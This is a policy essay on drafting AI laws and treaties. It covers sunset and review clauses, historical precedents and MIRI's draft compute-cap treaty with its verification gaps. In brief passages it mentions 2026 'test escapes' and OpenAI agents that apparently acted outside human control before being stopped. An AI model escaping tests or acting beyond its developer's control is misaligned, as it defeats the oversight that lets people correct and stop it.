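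Congress cannot copy the European Parliament's veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule an official only by passing a law through both houses and presenting it to the President. The nearest lawful substitute is a notice period, which gives Congress time to pass such a law before the official's decision takes effect. These federal doctrines do not limit California's legislature, which is bound by the state's own constitution and courts.

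### Wording that should survive

A federal clause for a compute threshold might read:

> The Commissioner shall review the compute threshold every six months. The Commissioner may by rule raise it, lower it or replace it with another measure, so that this Act covers models able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon and, as far as practicable, no others. If a review ends without a rule, the threshold falls by half. No compute threshold may be lower than 10^24 operations. A rule takes effect 60 days after the Commissioner sends it to Congress with the evidence and reasons for it.

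The stated danger serves as the intelligible principle and also guides the Commissioner in deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. Because the threshold halves automatically, officials cannot keep an old number by doing nothing. The minimum of 10^24, about $1.4 million of computing at the same chip prices, prevents the agency from extending the law to very small developers without going back to Congress. The power to replace the measure is the part most likely to be challenged, but without it the agency could face the same trouble that export officials had with MTOPS.

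The Commissioner will probably rely on outside researchers to estimate how fast training methods are improving. The statute should not make a private group's published figure binding, because the Court has struck down a law that let some coal companies set rules for the rest of their industry. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to prepare figures for an agency because the agency reviewed them and made the final decision. The Commissioner can likewise publish an outside estimate, invite objections, and then adopt or correct it.

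## Setting the clock with sunset and review clauses

Updating a threshold keeps a law applied to the right models, but the official who updates it does not have to consider whether the law is still a good idea. Legislators can require that reconsideration by writing a date into the law. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the reviewer finds. Both clauses depend on a date, whereas a moratorium that ends on a condition requires someone to certify that circumstances have changed.

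The default outcome if the date arrives and nobody has acted usually matters more than the length of the term, though drafters tend to argue about the length. The default decides which side has to win a new vote.

| If the deadline passes in silence | Example | Who needs a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| The rule ends | The 1899 Hague ban on bombing from balloons | People who want to keep the rule |
| The rule stays | Australia's 2002 ban on human cloning; France's bioethics laws | People who want to change it |
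| The rule tightens | The American "learning period" for spaceflight, after which officials may write safety rules | People who want to remain free of rules |

Silence is common. States missed a 2023 deadline for deep-seabed mining rules, for example, and most legislatures have far more business than time.

### Five years without bombs from balloons

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed that the first Hague Peace Conference discuss a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that people speculated a great deal about future aircraft. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued for a short ban. He reasoned that balloons could not yet hit a target, but a better machine might one day strike accurately and shorten a war.

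On July 29, 1899, states at the International Peace Conference adopted Declaration (IV,1), which for five years barred armies from using balloons to launch explosives or other projectiles. The ban extended to "other new methods of a similar nature" but applied only in wars between states that had accepted it. The definition was good because it would probably have covered airplanes, which nobody had yet flown.

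The problem was the ban's five-year term, which ran from September 4, 1900 to September 4, 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). China ratified it in November 1904 and so was bound for less than ten months. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903, but no army had a useful bomber before the ban lapsed. Russia and Japan, which had both accepted the ban, fought a war during its term and signed the peace treaty the day after it expired.

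States tried again in October 1907. *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915) extends the new ban to the close of a third peace conference. Britain and the United States ratified it, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. Some of these countries were now developing airships, so a ban that had required them to give up almost nothing in 1899 had become a real sacrifice. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, in the first airplane bombing raid. The First World War then prevented the third conference from meeting, so the 1907 ban is formally still in force, but it has no practical effect.

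A ban on a capability that does not exist yet can easily expire before there is anything to forbid if its term starts at signature. The invented clause on self-improving systems had this fault, which a drafter can correct by counting its five years from the day the trigger condition is met. The 1907 text shows the risk of tying the end to an event instead, since the event may never happen.

### Australia's review of its cloning ban

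Australia's Parliament passed two linked acts in December 2002. The *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* banned all human cloning, whether for research or to produce a child. The *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* let scientists obtain licenses to use embryos left over from fertility treatment. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context*, a 2008 journal article, explains that both acts required the same committee to review them three years after royal assent.

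The research act also contained a sunset clause, which worked in the opposite direction from the Hague ban. At first, scientists could do research that destroyed embryos only if the embryos had been created before April 5, 2002, so that nobody would create more to supply laboratories. That restriction lapsed in April 2005. Parliament had therefore set the restriction to expire automatically, while the ban on cloning would stay until Parliament changed it.

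John Lockhart, a former Federal Court judge, led the review. *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* (Beran, 2005) reported that the committee took six months, read more than 1,000 written submissions and heard more than 100 people in person. The Legislation Review Committee (2005) delivered its findings on December 19, 2005, exactly three years after the cloning act received assent, and supported cloning embryos for research.

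The committee could only advise, and Prime Minister John Howard's government at first declined to change the law. Senator Kay Patterson, who had been health minister when Parliament passed the ban, then introduced her own bill, and the main parties let members vote as they wished. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006. One senator could have preserved the total ban by changing sides, because a tied vote fails in the Australian Senate. The House of Representatives agreed in December by 82 to 62. The new law let scientists apply for a license to create cloned embryos for research, but placing one in a woman remained a crime.

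This is probably the best result that a review clause has produced for a law on a new technology. The clause gave supporters of change a date, a respected report and a specific proposal. The ban stayed in force during the debate, so its supporters did not have to fear what would happen in the meantime. If the whole act had expired after three years, anyone could have tried to clone a baby in Australia for almost a year while Parliament decided what to do.

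The 2006 amendments required another review after three years, according to NHMRC, Australia's medical research council. The Legislation Review Committee, led by Peter Heerey, reported in 2011. Its *Report of the independent review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning* recommended keeping the law's basic structure and made 33 recommendations, mostly to update or clarify the law. A second review that finds little to change is still worthwhile if it costs little.

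### The learning period for spaceflight

In 2004 the US Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but the same act barred it from using most of that power for eight years. Congress wanted companies to gain experience before officials wrote rules for them. The FAA could still set requirements for crews and make companies warn passengers of the risks in writing. It could also respond to a death, a serious injury or a dangerously close call.

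Congress has extended this "learning period" at least seven times. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) and the notes in *51 U.S.C. Chapter 509*.

| When Congress acted | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | October 1, 2015 | About 3 years |
| November 2015 | October 1, 2023 | 8 years |
| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 | 3 months |
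| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 | 9 weeks |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 | 3 years |

When the Congressional Research Service published *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* in November 2026, the end date was still January 1, 2028, which makes the period 23 years long instead of the original eight.

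In 2015 Congress ordered a series of reports on whether the industry was ready for regulation. The FAA concluded in 2023 that it was. The RAND Corporation, whose independent review Congress had also required, recommended letting the moratorium expire. RAND found no sign that the moratorium had helped companies agree on safety standards, although giving them time to do so was one of the main arguments for it. The companies unanimously disagreed, and their advisory committee thought regulation should wait until flights were routine, which "could take decades". Congress sided with the companies and asked for no further reports when it extended the moratorium in December 2024.

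The companies have a reasonable case. Passengers volunteer and know the risks, and none had died by November 2026. A test flight killed a pilot in 2014, but accident investigators did not recommend new regulations. There had been only 51 licensed or permitted missions by May 2025, and a senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before engineers had found the safest ones. But if 23 years is the right length, Congress in 2004 should have chosen a measure of experience instead of a date. The FAA listed signs of readiness in 2017, such as the size of the industry and its progress on standards, but set no target numbers, so both sides could claim that the same evidence supported them.

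The default favored regulation, since the FAA would have gained its full power if Congress had done nothing. But the default did little, because a small, organized industry could get a sentence added to large bills that Congress had to pass anyway, including stopgap spending bills, aviation bills and the annual defense act. Future passengers had no comparable lobby. A statute can call for a separate vote on each renewal, but a later Congress is free to ignore that.

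Even after the learning period expires, new protections would take years to arrive. Under its 2023 plan, the FAA expected to need about three and a half years to turn an industry committee's recommendations into a final rule. If it starts drafting in January 2028 and keeps to that pace, it will finish the rule in mid-2031. Congress could have shortened the wait by letting the FAA propose rules during the learning period and barring only their enforcement.

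Supporters of a temporary bar on AI regulation often present it as a similar chance to learn. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the bar had become law, companies would have had good reason to seek an extension in year nine. The spaceflight argument also fits AI poorly, because space tourists agree to risk their own safety, while most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm will not have agreed to the risk.

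### How France keeps its appointments

France has had general laws on bioethics since 1994, covering subjects such as organ donation, fertility treatment and research on embryos. Each has required Parliament to re-examine it within a set period. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une catharsis* calls this clause a legal curiosity and says the regular date for review is partly theoretical.

| Law | Promised re-examination | Next general revision | Time taken |
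|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | Within 5 years | August 2004 | 10 years |
| August 2004 | Within 5 years | July 2011 | 7 years |
| July 2011 | Within 7 years | August 2021 | 10 years |
| August 2021 | Within 7 years | Planned for 2028 | |

Under the first three laws, revisions were due after a total of 17 years, but Parliament took 27. It was still late after the interval was lengthened from five years to seven. The bill that became the 2021 law reached Parliament in July 2019, already a year late, and took two more years to pass, partly because of the pandemic. Parliament has also acted between revisions, as in 2013, when it changed the rules on embryo research.

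The 2021 law also requires an evaluation within four years. OPECST, the parliamentary office responsible, examined the resulting report on June 25, 2026, nearly 11 months after the deadline. According to OPECST's *Examen du rapport d’information sur l’évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026), the report ran to 400 pages and made 80 recommendations. In their summary, *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026) expect that the report will need updating before the 2028 revision.

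The reviews are late but thorough. Before each one, the national ethics committee organizes public debates, which in 2026 drew about 20,000 people to 330 events (CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026)). The committee's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, told members of Parliament that he had changed his mind and now defended the seven-year cycle (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2026)). He said that the hardest questions cut across several fields, and that a general review lets the public, experts and legislators consider them together.

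A late review does less harm when the old law stays in force than when a sunset clause ends part of it. The 2004 law banned research on embryos but let officials authorize exceptions for five years. The period for granting them ended in February 2011, five months before Parliament finished its revision, so scientists with new projects had to wait. A legislature that regularly misses its review dates should be careful about making provisions expire on those dates.

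### Whether deadlines make legislators think again

Legal scholars disagree about sunset clauses. Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), argues that they suit new and uncertain risks, because legislators can use what they learn during a law's first term when they vote on whether to renew it. Rebecca Kysar argues against them in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), drawing largely on American tax law, where Congress has repeatedly renewed a collection of expiring tax breaks. Each deadline gives companies a reason to lobby and legislators a chance to raise money from them, but produces little new thinking.

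American states ran the largest trial of sunset clauses. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 of them passed laws under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviewing every licensing board took a lot of staff time, and legislators closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, gave it a permanent staff, and has abolished dozens of agencies and altered many more.

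The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, provides evidence both for and against sunset clauses. Sixteen of its provisions were set to expire on December 31, 2005. Congress granted two short extensions and then, in March 2006, made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the others. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls. At the next deadline, in June 2015, opponents let the provisions lapse for a day, and Congress then ended the bulk collection. The remaining powers expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them.

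Legislators had held the same debate at several earlier deadlines without such a result, but by 2015 the public had evidence and some members were willing to let the law expire. A sunset clause gives critics leverage, but they also need facts, so a statute on secret or fast-moving work should require a public report well before each expiry date.

### The clocks in AI law

The EU's AI Act has review clauses but no general expiry. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, sets the main dates:

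- Every year, the Commission considers whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether to widen the high-risk categories, add transparency duties or strengthen supervision. It must also evaluate the AI Office by the first of these dates.
- By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it reports on the whole Act.
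- By August 2, 2031, it assesses how well enforcement has worked.

If the Commission or the legislature does nothing, the Act continues unchanged. That default suits a law meant to protect people, but the review intervals are long. The first report on the whole Act comes five years after it entered into force, and the legislature would then need time to amend it. In the meantime, the Commission can change the compute threshold but not the exemption for research and testing. The test escapes of 2026 raised doubts about that exemption three years before the general review.

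S. 2938, the American bill on federal testing, has a sunset clause that would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. It had not left committee by mid-2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Department of Energy would set up the program within 90 days, send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update the plan every year.

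The program has an end date, but the separate section that sets out developers' duties does not. That section requires every developer of an advanced system to participate in the program, forbids those who have not participated from deploying such a system, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. If Congress let the program lapse, developers could no longer participate in it, and the bill, read literally, would ban the deployment of every new advanced model.

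A court would probably avoid that result by holding that the duty to participate ended with the program, since Congress is unlikely to have intended to ban advanced AI by closing a testing office. But a company facing penalties of $1 million a day would not want to rely on a probable reading, and the two possible defaults, no federal testing and no deployment, are very different. One sentence could settle the matter by stating what happens to developers' duties when the program ends.

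The yearly plan would expire along with the program, so Congress would stop receiving information just as the rules became uncertain. A better bill would keep the reporting duty for a year or two after the sunset and require a final evaluation perhaps 18 months before the sunset, while there was still time to legislate.

### Three review schedules compared

Suppose a law on advanced AI takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the best model scores 150 on an official capability index. The score rises by 1 point a month until the end of June 2029. Then AI starts to speed up AI research, and the score rises by 3 points a month. By January 1, 2032, it reaches 270.

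The legislature could have chosen a single review after five years, a review every January, or a review whenever the score has risen 24 points since the last one.

| Schedule | Reviews begin | Largest rise between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years | January 2032 | 120 points |
| Every year | January of 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032 | 36 points |
| After a 24-point rise | January 2029, January 2030, September 2030, May 2031, January 2032 | 24 points |

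The five-year review misses the whole change. The yearly schedule and the capability trigger require the same number of reviews, but the capability trigger places them where they are needed. The first two yearly reviews cover periods when the score rose only 12 points, and the yearly schedule then falls behind.

Tying reviews to an index also has weaknesses that a calendar does not. An index has a margin of error, so the true rise might be several points smaller than a measured rise of 24. Companies that dislike reviews could hold back their best scores. If progress stalled, no review would begin, even if the law was doing harm, such as driving small developers out of business. And a steady score doesn't measure how many people have access to a dangerous model. The law therefore needs a date as well, so that a review starts after a 24-point rise or after two years, whichever comes first.

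None of the schedules accounts for the time a review takes. Australia needed about 18 months to get from the start of the Lockhart review to the final vote, even though nobody delayed it for very long. At 3 points a month, the score would rise 54 points in that time, and two more reviews would have started before the first produced a law. A 90-day limit on the reviewer's report would cut the rise during the reviewer's work to 9 points but would not make the legislature act faster.

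The default has to cover the rest. A clause might read:

> The Commissioner shall begin a review of this Act when the capability index has risen 24 points since the last review began, or two years after the last review began, whichever comes first, and shall report to the legislature within 90 days. If the Commissioner reports that the safeguards required by this Act are no longer adequate, the stricter safeguards in Schedule 2 take effect 180 days after the report unless the legislature provides otherwise. The power to order a developer to stop training expires five years after its first use unless the legislature renews it.

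The legislature writes Schedule 2 at the start, so the Commissioner chooses when the stricter safeguards apply but not what they are. Companies that object have six months to persuade the legislature, and the spaceflight companies showed that industry is well able to do that. The safeguards have no expiry date because a lapse could expose the public to harm that the legislature could not later undo.

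The power to stop training has the opposite default because officials could misuse it, and they should have to return to the legislature and defend how they used it. The five-year term starts when the power is first used, so it cannot expire before anyone has needed it, as the ban on bombing from balloons did.

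## Writing treaties that leave the rule for later

Treaty negotiators often agree on a principle while a technology is distant and leave the detailed rule for later. They do this because a missed deadline is harder to recover from in treaty talks than in a legislature, which can still pass its law by majority vote the following year. States need each other's consent to try again, and by then some of them may have the technology and want no rule at all.

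Governments agree more easily at that stage because none of them knows whether it will be ahead or what the rule will make it give up. Negotiators who insist on settling everything at once may end up with no treaty, as in the United Nations cloning talks. But when the technology arrives, every government can see who gains from a rule, and the country in the lead has the least reason to write one.

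### The Outer Space Treaty

States negotiated the Outer Space Treaty at the United Nations and opened it for signature in January 1967. Article IV bars them from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Article II rules out "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The US Senate consented with no votes against, according to Defense Daily, and the treaty came into force that October.

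Both rules have held, mainly because the superpowers gave up little by accepting them. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control than a missile in a silo, so neither superpower gave up a weapon it badly wanted. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, and neither could have held territory there. When American astronauts planted a flag in 1969, Congress declared that it was not a claim of sovereignty. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them where communications satellites hover, but other states ignored the claims.

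The weapons rule survived an early test partly because the United States read it narrowly. In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a system that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. He argued that this would not breach the treaty because the orbit would be incomplete. The rule may now face a harder test, since American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that year that would have reaffirmed the ban.

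The Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite. The Arms Control Association's paper *Outer Space Treaty* lists no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about activities in space. The treaty also leaves "weapons of mass destruction" undefined and does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

The rule on appropriation is vague about companies and minerals. A state must authorize and supervise its companies in space, so it can hardly give one a piece of the Moon that the state could not claim itself. But a company might dig up ice without claiming the ground. Supporters of mining compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Opponents reply that taking everything of value from a place is appropriation by use. States did not have to choose between these readings in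 1967, because nobody could yet mine in space.

### The Moon Agreement

In December 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, meant to settle the question. Its members agreed to establish an international regime for the Moon's natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible" (full article in *UNISPACE +50* (2018)). It also made the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and said the regime should share the benefits fairly among members, with special regard for poorer countries.

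The treaty does not specify who decides when mining is about to become feasible. An engineer might say it is after a successful test, while an investor might wait for a profit. That stage is also a bad time to negotiate rules, because anyone close to mining will already have spent heavily and will resist new conditions. The treaty put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after it came into force, but no mining regime resulted.

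The Moon Agreement did not come into force until July 11, 1984, after Austria became the fifth state to ratify it, according to the United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979). A 2019 United Nations paper counted only 18 members, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) reports that none of the members in 2018 launched its own astronauts or planned to.

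Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) observe that critics object almost entirely to the common heritage principle. They consider most of these objections unjustified, and may be right about what the words require, since the details were still open to negotiation. But although the drafters postponed the rule, a government with a space industry still had to accept the principle of sharing before it knew how much it would have to share, and this frightened the countries whose membership mattered.

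National laws then filled the gap. In 2015 the US Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, in the same act that extended the spaceflight learning period to 2023. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The accords state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and provide for "safety zones" around signatories' operations. More than 50 countries have signed, including Australia, which also belongs to the Moon Agreement, but China and Russia have not.

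The signatories have gone a long way toward settling the question the 1967 treaty left open, in favor of the countries most likely to mine. Nobody has yet mined the Moon commercially, so other states could still negotiate a different rule, but they would have to persuade countries whose companies have planned around existing national laws.

### The two-year clock for seabed mining

The drafters of seabed law gave themselves a deadline. Parts of the deep ocean floor hold nodules rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals beyond national waters common heritage and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. Industrial countries objected to the original mining terms, so states agreed on changes in 1994. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) explains that the convention and the 1994 agreement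 give the Authority the job of writing the rules for commercial mining.

The 1994 agreement contains a clause for a government that gets tired of waiting:

1. A member whose company intends to apply for permission to mine asks the Authority's Council to finish the rules.
2. The Council has two years to adopt them.
3. If it fails and the company has applied, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan, using the convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

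Nauru, a Pacific island state that now calls itself Naoero, invoked the clause in 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Council had not adopted rules when the deadline passed on July 9, 2023, and that month it declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had. Lawyers disagree about whether the third step lets the Council refuse an application, because "consider" suggests that it may and "approve" suggests that it may not. NORI appears never to have tested the clause by applying.

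The deadline put little pressure on the governments that opposed mining. The Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules, so any of its 36 members can hold them up. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause by the end of July 2026. While the Council had no rules and no application, these countries had the pause they wanted without having to win a vote.

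The Metals Company then looked for a way around the convention through the United States, which had never joined it. In 1980 Congress had passed a law to license seabed mining, an industry that did not yet exist, as a stopgap until a treaty applied to the country. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days.

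The Authority's main leverage over the company is its subsidiaries' exploration contracts. The Authority's legal and technical commission opened an inquiry into NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, over the attempt to mine under American law, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). The two subsidiaries have also sued the Authority, in what EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Yet in July 2026 the Council extended NORI's contract by five years, after finding that it met the criteria for renewal. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish the rules at the same meeting. The Council asked for written proposals by October 1, according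 to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

The Metals Company's US seabed mining permit was still undecided in early November, and the company expected an answer by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Officials had certified an exploration application, one of the steps toward a license. Conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

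The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law, which binds states through their general practice, still requires it to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects before mining. Sediment stirred up by mining will drift beyond the licensed block of seabed. Customary law gives other states grounds to complain, but it provides no permit system or inspectors.

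A better clause would have specified what happens after the deadline:

> If the Council has not adopted rules within two years of a request, the interim rules in Annex 1 apply until it does. A company loses its rights under this Agreement if it or an affiliate carries out the activity under a license issued outside the Agreement.

The interim rules should be strict enough that companies want the Council to finish the permanent rules, but workable enough that companies do not leave. States would have to negotiate the interim rules at the start, when they know least, so Annex 1 might have to begin with very small operations. The second sentence would penalize the use of American law even though the United States is not a member.

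### MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published the full text of a treaty to prevent it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's version gives more detail on numbers, inspectors and enforcement.

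The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its working rules rely on training compute. Any unauthorized development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

| Training run | Rule | Cost of reaching the limit, at the chip prices used earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free | About $14,000 |
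| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only methods on an approved list | About $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions | |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | About $140,000 |

The ban begins at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. According to the draft, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher would have preferred limits based on capability, but notes that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

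The draft would also make states stop research on more efficient training methods and AI chips, while allowing applications such as medical diagnosis, because efficiency gains reduce the computation a capability requires. At the threefold yearly improvement the paper uses as its estimate, a capability that took 10^24 operations at the start would take 3.7 × 10^22 three years later, when the treaty's first review conference is due, and inspectors would still see that run. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 4.6 × 10^21 and need no approval.

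### Lowering the limits

The draft lets a technical body under an Executive Council change the limits later. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. If waiting poses a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either member can block that approval.

This is much faster than the Seabed Authority, but the default is wrong. If the two governments disagreed about an emergency cut, the old, looser limit would return on day 31. The draft is also unclear about ordinary changes. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" them, but Article XIV lets it make them itself, subject to a veto. If Article XIV governs, an ordinary cut would stand if the Council did not act, while an emergency cut would lapse.

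| Agreement | What the drafters left for later | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Whether extracting resources is appropriation | Each state follows its own reading |
| Moon Agreement | The whole mining regime | Non-members write their own laws |
| 1994 seabed agreement | The commercial mining rules | The Council may have to judge an application without them |
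| MIRI's draft | New compute limits | An emergency cut lapses after 30 days |

An emergency cut could instead stay in force until both members voted to lift it. The United States and China would probably object to giving an international official that much power, though they could limit it by capping the size of any one cut. Other countries' complaint is that the two Council members could amend the entire treaty without their votes. Scher defends a small Council as quick and realistic, and would let it add members. But a government that has to give up control of its chips may want more influence than it would get by attending a review conference every three years.

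### Can anyone verify it?

The draft's verification rules concentrate on chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether a facility was running old models or training new ones. If the evidence was inconclusive, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

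A state could still hide some chips. Scher thinks that intelligence services can find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but is unsure about 1,000 and expects trouble below 100. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, while 1,000 would need 12 days. Inspectors might well miss a site with 1,000 chips, which could therefore break the main limit in under two weeks.

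The reply is that cheating requires people as well as chips. Perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so states could interview them, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The limit also leaves a margin of safety, because models trained with somewhat more than 10^24 operations in 2025 did not threaten humanity. A thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26. That margin lasts only as long as the research ban works, and a small team with a better method is the hardest thing for inspectors to find.

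The procedure for inspecting suspicious sites has a more basic fault. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, which would help them but not a smaller country with no spy satellites.

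Progress in AI has also already weakened the draft. It restricts training but mostly lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher warns that once models can do so, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which would require more intrusive checks. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that such models now exist, so a treaty signed today would need rules on inference that the 2025 text mostly lacks.

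### States that stay out or leave

A country that never joined could train the AI systems that members had agreed not to train. Scher estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. The draft tries to use that time to cut off supplies to non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make the chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. A country that joined could keep its chips under supervision, which gives most governments a reason to sign.

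If sanctions failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Members would agree not to treat these as aggression. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and most international lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack. A nuclear-armed target might also retaliate, whatever the members had agreed.

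Scher replies that frightened governments would act anyway, as the United States and Israel did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and that written terms might restrain them. The draft makes force a last resort, bans annexation and requires the attacker to state publicly what would end the operation. The Executive Council reviews each action afterward, but its decisions need consensus, so either founding member could block a decision against its own attack.

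The exit terms are just as strict. A state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control, but it must give 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and would still face Protective Actions afterward. These terms could restrain a small country. A superpower that had decided its survival was at stake would probably keep its chips, and the other superpower would have to choose between racing and going to war. The paper mentions firmer guarantees, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

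### What states had agreed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, governments had agreed to nothing close to this. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights and democracy, leaves out national defense and sets no limit on what anyone may build.

The United States and China have mostly exchanged principles. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but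 Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

"Human control" has the same weakness as "about to become feasible", because no one has the job of deciding whether it exists. One government could say that people lost control of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, while another could say that people kept control because they eventually stopped the agents.

According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Governments face no consequences for missing that deadline, and the Seabed Authority missed even a legally binding one. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported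 that neither the United States nor China signed it.

Scher accepts that governments do not yet have the will for the full treaty and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel is a natural place to begin because neither government would have to give up chips or admit inspectors. The two governments could define a reportable incident as any case of an AI system acting outside its developer's control on someone else's network, and promise to report each one within 72 hours.

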